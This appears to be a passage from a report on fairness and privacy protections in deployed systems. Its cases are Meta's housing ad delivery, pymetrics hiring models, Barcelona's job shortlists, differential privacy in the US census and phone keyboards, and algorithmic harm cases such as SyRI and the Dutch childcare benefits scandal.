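Meta knows the sex of most users because they state it, but it has no record of their race. It estimates race from surname and postcode with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a standard method that gives a probability for each group. It assigns a user to a group only when the probability reaches 50%. It then adds random noise to the number of impressions each racial group has received, under the rules of differential privacy. The bid adjustments and the compliance reports use these noisy counts.

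Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance, explains in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) how the noise can affect whether Meta appears to meet its targets. Noise pushes some advertisements across the 10% line in each direction. If more of them lie just above the line than just below it, noise raises coverage overall. Guidehouse found that more lay just below, so noise was unlikely to have helped Meta in this way. Meta also replaces negative noisy counts with zero, which can make the variance look smaller for advertisements with few impressions. Guidehouse considered this reasonable.

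### What the official reviewer found

Guidehouse confirmed that Meta met every target for May to August 2024. The table covers housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, which are the great majority. It also includes figures from Guidehouse's first review in 2023, when the targets were lower.

| Variance limit | Coverage, first review | Final target | Coverage, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
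| Sex, 10% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Coverage was slightly lower when advertisements with 300 to 1,000 impressions were included, but still above the targets for that larger set. The settlement allows some advertisements to exceed the 10% limit for race, and about one in seven of those in the table did.

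Guidehouse's own calculation of coverage matched Meta's exactly. Meta therefore did the sums correctly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and could not count impressions itself. It tested parts of the process on artificial data and found that Meta's sampling of users was not biased and that coverage was sensitive to the 50% rule for assigning race. It also estimated that the known gaps in Meta's data, such as impressions missing because a user's postcode was unknown, could have inflated the results by less than the margin by which Meta had beaten its targets. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the government's consent.

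### Thirty-six paired advertisements

The reviews do not show what would have happened without the system, or what it costs anyone. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured both in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Meta switches the system on when an advertiser declares that an advertisement is for housing, so the researchers ran the same advertisement twice, once with that declaration and once without it. Meta's rules require the declaration for real housing advertisements, so they used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service instead.

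Each advertisement ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. The researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex, to build audiences with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an advertisement, but not their race. For the race experiments, the researchers therefore took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, so they could infer a viewer's race from their region. Six advertisements, two characteristics and three audiences made 36 pairs.

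The system did what the settlement required. It reduced variance by race from above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, so the system may explain less of Meta's high coverage for sex than of its coverage for race.

These figures may be circular. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the system on, and those advertisements were bound to look close to their own average. But the researchers also checked which voters Meta had matched to user accounts, and 43% of the matched accounts belonged to Black people. Their estimate of the eligible ratio was 42%, so it was probably about right.

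With the system on, the average advertisement also reached 9.82% fewer people, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. Both figures reflect the same effect, because a fixed budget that reaches fewer people must cost more per person. The two versions of each advertisement went to different audiences to stop them bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may have differed within individual pairs. Repeating each test on three randomly chosen audiences makes such differences less likely to explain the average results.

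Meta has also voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair product advertisement, which Meta's algorithms showed mainly to Black women by default. Without the system, Black users received 60–65% of the impressions. When the researchers labelled the advertisement as housing, the share fell to 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible ratio. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the share was still 55–60%, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit that applies to housing. The test used only one advertisement shown to three audiences, but the difference is large. Meta had legally binding targets for housing but not for employment or credit.

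### Levelling down

An organisation can close a gap between two groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. This is called levelling down. Some mitigation methods did this in the laboratory tests on images and text.

Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs that advertised the hair product. In four of them, both groups saw less of the advertisement when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost much more exposure than the other gained. Missing an advertisement for a hair product does little harm, but if the advertisement were for a flat to rent, the same pattern would mean that fewer Black people and fewer white people heard about it, and the variance would still improve.

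The settlement does not prevent this, since it sets no minimum for the number of people an advertisement must reach. Variance also counts impressions rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman counts as perfectly equal. Coverage gives every advertisement the same weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets by correcting small advertisements and leaving the largest ones alone.

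To see how much this could matter, the researchers analysed nearly 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures. The target for race allows 19% of advertisements to exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta exploits this, and housing advertisements may not follow the same pattern as political ones. But the official reviews would not reveal such exploitation, because they check the percentage of advertisements, not impressions. The researchers recommend separate targets for small and large advertisements.

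Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system accounts for only race and sex, and only one at a time. The government's complaint also covered colour, religion, disability, family status and national origin. Because the system handles race and sex separately, an advertisement could reach the right proportions of women and of Black people but very few Black women. Kearns and colleagues described the same problem for group fairness in general.

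### A simpler alternative

Imana and colleagues also ran four separate $5 campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared them with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the large majority of 36 comparisons, the separate campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. Levelling down is therefore a result of how Meta designed its system, not an unavoidable consequence of balancing an audience.

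The researchers do not offer this as a finished solution. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and the number of campaigns grows quickly as more characteristics are added. Ordinary advertisers also do not know the race of their audience, and the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target people by protected characteristics. The researchers suggest that Meta could divide the budgets itself, but it would then have to sort individual users by estimated race, and the U.S. Department of Justice's letter to the court limits those estimates to aggregate measurements. The method with fewer drawbacks for advertisers and viewers therefore treats people more openly according to race.

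### Why one correction lasted longer

Amsterdam's correction failed within months, while Meta's coverage was higher in 2024 than in the first review. One reason may be that the developers of Smart Check corrected their model once, using old cases, and then relied on new applicants being similar to the old ones. Meta's system keeps measuring the imbalance and adjusting for it while each advertisement runs, so it depends much less on past data.

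Meta also had an easier property to control, because it can count impressions within hours, whereas Amsterdam could not tell whether a flag was wrong until an official had investigated the case. A welfare office that copied Meta's method would get feedback slowly and from people who might be biased. It could quickly equalise the proportion of each group that it flags, but Amsterdam chose a different criterion, and equal proportions would ignore any real difference between groups in how often applications contain mistakes.

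The Meta trial also gives firmer evidence of cause than the Amsterdam one. The paired advertisements had randomly chosen audiences and otherwise differed only in the declaration, so the researchers could attribute the average change to Meta's system. In Amsterdam, the applicants, the period and the procedure all changed between the test and the pilot. The city could have randomly assigned half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, then had investigators judge the flags without knowing where they came from. That would have shown whether the model was really no better than the staff and exposed fewer people to an unproven system.

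Amsterdam's data, however, measures harm much more directly than the advertising experiments did. Each wrong flag in the pilot sent a person's application to an investigator for no good reason. The advertising experiments measured who saw an advertisement for golf or a hair product, which is only indirectly related to who gets a flat. No published evaluation of Meta's system has tracked whether more people applied for housing or moved into it.

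### After the court's oversight ended

The settlement expired on 27 June 2026, ending the court's supervision and the requirement that an outside reviewer check the figures. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no review later than December 2024. Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced whether the system is still running, or with what targets. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of use, recorded on 9 July 2026 that Meta still required advertisers to declare housing advertisements and restricted how they could target them. That declaration used to switch the system on, but the requirement alone does not show that Meta still adjusts the bids. An outsider could check by repeating the paired test, which costs $40 per pair.

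## What records of deployed systems show: hiring software and private statistics

The Amsterdam pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, too few to rule out chance. The records that companies and agencies routinely keep can cover millions of people. Outsiders rarely see these records, but the records can show whether a protection kept working after it passed its tests.

The largest such record for hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto their findings.

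### How pymetrics tried to prevent bias

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that were supposed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics had at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the same games, then trained a model to distinguish their results from those of other people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. About 42% of applications were not recommended, and because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, usually no human considered these.

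Pymetrics aimed to satisfy the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US regulators use to decide which hiring procedures to examine more closely. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. In a brochure for employers, the company said it would "proactively debias each of our algorithms" (pymetrics, 2023).

An audit supports this claim as it applies to building the models. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reported on the company's source code as it stood in the summer of 2020. Before releasing a model, a developer had to run it on a "bias group" of typically more than 10,000 earlier players, with equal numbers from each protected group. If any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8, the developer had to change the model or abandon it. The auditors tried and failed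 to get a biased model past this check by manipulating the training data. A careless developer could have skipped the check, but a colleague had to review each model against a list of more than 100 questions.

pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's authors worked there, though the auditors kept control of the results. The more serious limitation is the audit's scope. It covered tests before release, and the two sides had agreed to leave out the company's checks on real applicants.

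### How pooling hides a disparity

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, pymetrics passed. Its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar results.

But US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, and the pooled figures can look fine when individual jobs do not. Suppose pymetrics screens applicants for a warehouse job and a job in finance:

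| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Finance | 35 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.64 |
| Both together | 105 of 200 | 115 of 200 | 0.91 |

The advantage in the warehouse conceals the disadvantage in finance, which is no comfort to a Black applicant who wants to be an analyst.

Pooling can even hide a disparity that exists in every job. Suppose the warehouse model recommends 80% of White and 62% of Black applicants, and the finance model recommends 40% and 30%. Both fail the rule. If 90% of Black applicants apply to the warehouse and White applicants split evenly between the two jobs, the pooled rates are 60% for White applicants and 58.8% for Black applicants. Black applicants look almost as successful as White applicants only because most of them applied for the job that was easier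 to get.

Bommasani and colleagues tested every position with at least 30 applicants who said they belonged to the racial group in question. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
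|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The last column is higher than the one before it for Black and Asian applicants because the failing positions attracted more applications than average. Among Black applicants, 30.70% applied to at least one of these positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but in the paper 26% is the share of applications. If the models for the failing positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

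Chance does not explain the result. Some of the 772 tests would show disparities by luck, and correcting for this reduced the number of failing positions for Black applicants from 136 to 82. The correction is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the findings, or about four of the 82 positions.

A bigger weakness is that about 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the people affected, since many Black applicants are missing from the totals and many positions had too few to test. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because people who answer a question about race may differ from those who skip it. The four-fifths rule is also an American standard, and many of the applicants were not American; London is the city that appears most often in the data.

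Adverse impact is not in itself illegal. An employer can defend a test that predicts job performance, but the study did not examine whether the games do. It also did not follow applicants to the final hiring decision. It shows that many people from some groups were less likely to get past the first stage, but not how many lost a job as a result, or whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well.

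### Why a tested model can fail with real applicants

pymetrics assembled the bias group from players who had applied for all sorts of jobs, whereas the people who later applied for a given job had chosen that job themselves. Suppose that 50% of White and 45% of Black players in the bias group score above the threshold, a comfortable ratio of 0.9. The job then attracts White applicants who score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than the White players in the bias group, while Black applicants score the same on average as the Black players in that group. The unchanged model now recommends 62% of White applicants and 45% of Black ones, and the ratio falls to 0.73.

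Some models may also have passed by luck, because developers tried different combinations of features from the games and checked them against the same bias group. With 2,000 players from each of five racial groups, chance typically moves the ratio by about 0.03. A model with a true ratio of 0.78 could therefore pass, but one at 0.6 would be very unlikely to. Some employers also asked for changes to the standard procedure. Wilson and colleagues reviewed one project in which the client had requested extensive changes to the bias test, but their conclusions do not cover customised models.

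The records are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. They also do not show that the protection was useless, because they include no comparison with models that pymetrics built without it. Nearly nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact on Black applicants, and models built without the protection might have done much worse. The company told its auditors that it kept testing models on real applicants after release. It therefore had the data to find most of the failing positions, but neither study establishes whether it found them or what it did next.

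### The same people rejected everywhere

Laboratory tests had already suggested that similar models reject the same applicants. At pymetrics, 42 models each served more than one employer. More often, employers used different models that received the same input, because the company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect every application a person made through pymetrics during that period.

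Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions, and 4% of those who applied to ten, received no recommendation for any of them. If decisions were independent and the rejection rate for each position was between 42% and 50%, the expected shares would be 3–6% after four applications and no more than 0.1% after ten. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 20 people. Most applicants, 84%, applied through pymetrics only once.

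Part of the excess may have causes other than shared software. People who get a job stop applying, so those who reach a tenth application are disproportionately people whom earlier employers rejected. To avoid such problems, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of 939 applicants, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also drew random sets of positions that each applicant might plausibly have considered. An applicant would have had to apply for 25 such positions to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

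It is harder to say whether these correlated rejections are unjust. Some people may be less suited to most of the jobs, and employers deciding independently would also tend to reject them. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability. They compared their results with a large experiment that sent invented applications to 108 US companies, where the rejections looked independent. But those applications were designed to be about equally attractive, so employers had little difference in quality to agree on. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the shared vendor caused the correlation. The stored game results are a better reason to think so, because they give every model the same errors about a person.

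### Five years of records in Barcelona

Staff at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, searched for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and chose whom to shortlist for employers. They did not use a model that anyone had tried to make fair. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

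Overall, men and women appeared to do equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell divided them by type of job and age:

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% |
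| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

There was no significant gap for jobs that paid less than €15,000. The data included no candidates over 55, although people over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the records. Comparing selection rates could not have revealed their absence.

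The overall parity is less certain than it looks, because the agency does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist to an employer. The gaps also have several possible explanations. The records contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% lack the candidate's gender. Staff shortlisted people with higher education about 40% less often than those who had finished only secondary school, perhaps because many vacancies were for simple jobs. Most of the highly educated candidates were women. The platform let staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, and the vendor did not disclose how the platform ranked candidates. Galdón-Clavell therefore does not attribute the disparities to the software, the staff or the candidates.

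The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the share of all candidates who were shortlisted fell from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would have halved the gap. The rest of the change looks real, because if there were about as many women as men, women's rate rose from roughly 69% of men's to roughly 87%. Yet there is no record that anyone retrained a model or tried to correct a bias. Auditors would have reached opposite conclusions about the same system in 2017 and 2022.

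### Why the US census adopted differential privacy

An agency that deploys privacy protections cannot count breaches that nobody notices, but it can publish the ε it used and measure how much the added noise distorts its figures.

The law requires the US Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential, but the Bureau publishes counts for millions of blocks, some with a single resident. In 2010 it protected those answers mainly by swapping the records of some similar households between places. It later tested this protection by trying to reconstruct people's answers from its own tables. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and colleagues used 34 of about 180 sets of published tables to reconstruct residents' sex, age, race and ethnicity. For 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, they could verify that every reconstructed record was correct.

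The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper had objected that many matches in an earlier version of this experiment could have arisen by chance, because guessing that a person has the same race as most of their neighbours is often correct. Abowd and colleagues responded by looking at people who differed from their neighbours. For 3.4 million of them, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the old method had failed, though an attacker would still need a source of names to attach to the records.

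For the 2020 census, the Bureau added random noise to its counts at every level from the nation to the block. It then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and the figures for small areas added up to those for larger ones. It left each state's total population exact, so the noise could not affect how many seats a state has in the House of Representatives. The noise could still affect district boundaries within a state, because mapmakers draw them from block data.

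In June 2021, the Bureau announced an ε of 17.14 for the redistricting data on people and 2.47 for the data on housing, with a δ of one in ten billion. A test version that spring had used 10.3 for people, and the Bureau raised the figure after data users asked for more accuracy. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 17.14 allows an observer's odds to grow by a factor of about 28 million. The proof doesn't rule out that someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that Anna had given a particular answer could become 97% sure of it.

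An attacker would do much worse in practice, because the total is spread across a very large number of counts at six geographical levels, and each count used only a small part of it. Abowd and colleagues also report that the 2020 method defends against the kind of reconstruction that succeeded on the 2010 tables, though this finding comes from a test of known attacks rather than from the proof.

### The effect on small places

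In tests on 2010 data, Bureau statisticians found that in towns of 200 to 249 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group was within five percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time. Figures for individual blocks were much less reliable. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that the published data placed 14 people in a block consisting of a bend in the Chicago River.

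Christopher Kenny and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*, found that the new system was about as accurate as swapping, the Bureau's previous method. Errors from either method were generally no larger than those from other sources, such as people the census misses, but they could be substantial in places with few residents. The noisy counts were too inaccurate to use before the Bureau adjusted them, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. Differential privacy distorted the figures for small communities, as its critics say, but so did swapping, whose distortions were harder to see because the Bureau kept the details secret.

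### The lawsuits and the ban

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy, and a three-judge panel refused in June to block it. America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued again in 2025 to force the release of new 2020 figures. According to 404 Media, judges ruled that it was too late to sue, and the group refiled the case in February 2026.

By then the dispute was also about how the census should treat noncitizens. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, released a strategy document in 2025 on republishing the 2020 census results without differential privacy and without noncitizens. The Census Project's *May 2026 Census Project Update* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the COUNT Act, that would require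 the Bureau to count citizens and noncitizens separately and prohibit differential privacy. Columbia Gorge News quoted a legal fellow at a policy organisation founded by Vought, who wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction".

On 4 June 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce ordered the Census Bureau to stop adding noise to any new statistics it publishes (*Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, 2026). The preferred method is now coarsening, which means giving less detail, for example by rounding numbers or grouping ages. Suppression, or leaving figures out, is a last resort. The ban covers swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method either (U.S. Census Bureau, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). The Bureau plans to publish a demonstration of its new approach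 in mid-2027 and to convert the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households, by 2029. Statistics already published, including the 2020 census, will not change.

Supporters of the order reasonably want census numbers that nobody has deliberately altered, but they will get fewer of them. The U.S. Census Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the detail for small areas and groups. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) points out that the Bureau developed noise methods from the 1970s on so that it could publish more about such places. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both.

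That prediction follows from how exact tables combine. Suppose one table shows 12 Korean residents aged 20 to 39 in a town, and another shows 11 aged 20 to 34. Together they reveal that one is between 35 and 39, and a third table may give that person's household type. The Bureau can look for such overlaps and remove them, but it has to check each new table against everything it has already published. Coarsening has no measure like ε that adds up the privacy loss across tables. The detailed tables may therefore omit the communities that critics of the noise wanted counted accurately.

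### Phone keyboards

Google's keyboard for Android phones, Gboard, suggests the next word with small language models that learn from what people type. Google trains them by federated learning, clipping each phone's update and adding noise to the combined result. The usual privacy proof assumes that the developer picks participants at random. Google cannot do this because phones take part only when they are idle, charging and connected to Wi-Fi. It therefore uses a method that needs no random selection but must limit how often the same phone takes part.

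The first model with a published guarantee, for Spanish, had an ε of 8.9 in 2022. By early 2024 Google had deployed more than 30 such models, with an ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and a δ of one in ten billion. If an observer is initially 1% sure that a certain phone contributed to the training, the strongest guarantee, with an ε of 0.994, keeps that belief below 2.7%. With an ε of 8.9 it can rise to 98.7%, and with an ε of 13.69 to 99.99%. Users who see only the phrase "differential privacy" cannot tell how strong their guarantee is.

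These guarantees protect everything one phone contributes to a model, which is better than protecting single sequences of text, as VaultGemma does. But each published figure is for one model, and the ε values add up if a phone helps train several. Google also adds the noise on its own servers, so the proof covers what others can learn from the finished model but not what Google could learn from the updates.

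Apple makes the opposite choice on the last point. When it looks for new words that people type, iPhones add noise before sending anything, so users do not have to trust Apple's servers. Apple's overview gives an ε of 8 for each contribution and allows two a day. Simple addition gives 16 a day and 112 a week, a level at which the formal guarantee offers a regular contributor no meaningful protection. Apple says that it removes identifiers from the contributions, which makes them harder to link to one person. That may well protect people, but it depends on a company's promise about how it handles data, and differential privacy was meant to make such promises unnecessary.

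### Why privacy guarantees last longer than fairness

An impact ratio describes how a model scores a particular group of applicants, so it can change when different people apply. The privacy guarantee given by ε still holds if Gboard's users start to write differently or an attacker buys a new database, because ε describes a computation that has already taken place. For a comparable guarantee, pymetrics would have needed a model that satisfied the four-fifths rule for any set of applicants, and only useless models, such as one that recommends everyone, can do that.

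Fairness can last if someone keeps measuring and correcting it, as Meta did with its housing advertisements. An employer could do the same for each position if enough applicants state their race. Privacy protection needs less supervision once the data is published, but the operator can still undo it. If the government republished exact 2020 census results, as envisaged in Vought's strategy document, the noise in the existing tables would protect almost no one. The 2026 order leaves the 2020 tables unchanged, but it shows that a later administration can drop a method despite its proven privacy guarantee.

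A large ε removes most of the advantage that differential privacy has over fairness methods. The mathematical guarantee still holds permanently, but at an ε of 17.14 it is so weak that people have to rely on tests of known attacks. Like bias tests, these can go out of date, in this case when someone finds a better attack or obtains better data about the population. A privacy failure is also harder to repair than a biased hiring model. An employer can replace the model and reconsider the applicants, but the Census Bureau cannot recall tables that anyone may have downloaded.

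## Case reports: harm from misuse and from systems that worked as intended

Case reports come from courts, parliaments, journalists and research teams, who start from a harm and work back to its cause. One well-documented case can show that a harm is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is, because investigators look where they already suspect something and many of the people affected never learn that a computer was involved.

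### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

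The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year, and it passed a standard fairness test because its predictions were well calibrated for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Their diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia were also worse.

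The difference arose because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible causes, such as transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudice. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". When something keeps sick patients away from treatment, less is spent on them, so a model that predicts costs correctly ranks them as less in need.

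They also repeat a common misreading of the study's best-known result, that the share of Black patients among those automatically selected would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. It measures the size of the disparity, not the effect of giving the model a better target.

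Obermeyer and colleagues separately tested redesign by training three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in what they predicted, and none used race. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
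|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing data. The paper mentions a plan to include the improvement in a future version but gives no results from hospital use.

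A better model would therefore have prevented much of this disparity. Doctors made the final decision for most patients, but their oversight did not prevent much of it. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

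The new target, a count of chronic conditions, may still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. The study also measured who missed out on extra support, but not how this affected their health. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers had to rule out a large effect of the programme on health within the same year, but any longer-term damage remains unknown.

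### SyRI and the right to privacy

The Dutch government's Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) linked records from several agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it worked. A foundation called the Information Bureau replaced names with codes, combined the agencies' files and compared them with a list of risk indicators. It then restored the names in the suspicious cases and sent those cases to the Ministry of Social Affairs, which examined them further. The government gave a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that rises sharply within a year. It kept the risk model, the algorithm and the ministry's method secret, even from parliament and the court, because it feared fraudsters would exploit them.

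Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court considered fighting fraud legitimate and thought it sensible to use new technology for it. But the law allowed the agencies to combine 17 broad categories of data, and nobody had to tell people that the system had processed their data or flagged them. According to the court's summary of the ruling, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The judges also saw a risk that the system would treat poverty or a migration background as a sign of fraud, and noted that the state had used it only in poor neighbourhoods.

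Better accuracy or equal error rates would not have saved SyRI, because the court could not have checked either. The system already had one built-in privacy measure, the codes, which kept the ministry from seeing the identities of people SyRI did not flag. Differential privacy could not have replaced them, because SyRI's output was a list of particular people. An explainable model might have helped, but only if the government had agreed to publish the explanation. The case may not have involved AI. The court found no sign that SyRI used deep learning, although the law would have allowed it.

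The judgment did not ban automated fraud detection, although some accounts treat it as a ban. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a court might approve a similar system if the government were more open about it. The state did not appeal and stopped using SyRI, which had apparently never found much fraud. The judges reviewed a law, not the treatment of a particular person, so the case does not show how many people SyRI wrongly flagged or what happened to them.

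### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The human consequences are much clearer in another Dutch case. During the 2010s, the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments that drove many into debt. Citing Amnesty International, Frimpong writes in *AI Debris* (2026) that from 2013 to 2019 the authority used a self-learning model to pick out suspicious applications, with dual nationality as a risk factor. The authority admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because of their dual nationality, according to DutchNews' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

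Writers on AI often present this as a case of algorithmic discrimination. That is part of the story, but the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes three practices that did not need an algorithm:

- The authority acted against whole groups. When it suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, it stopped the benefit of every parent registered there before checking whether any of them had done anything wrong. According to Herstel Toeslagen, the government's compensation website, it then lost or mishandled the documents that parents sent in.
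- It reclaimed all or nothing. Suppose a mother received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share. A proportionate rule might have cost her a few hundred euros, but the authority could demand the full €10,000.
- It applied the label "malice or gross negligence" too readily, and parents with that label could not get a payment plan.

The law had no exception for hardship, and the administrative courts upheld the harsh interpretation until October 2019.

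This inquiry's terms excluded risk profiles based on nationality, so its report is not evidence that the algorithm was harmless. A later inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), did examine the use of data. It concludes that fraud control violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that agencies made the harm worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores. It also blames badly drafted laws, budget cuts, a financial incentive to find fraud where there was none, and failures by parliament and the courts.

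Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection less discriminatory and spared some families. But any parent the model still selected would have faced the same all-or-nothing repayment demand, and parents at a suspect childcare organisation could lose their benefit without any risk score. Better accuracy might not have helped much, because the authority treated small mistakes as fraud, and a model that learned from the authority's decisions could become very good at finding people who make mistakes with forms. A proportionate repayment rule would have protected parents no matter how the authority had selected them.

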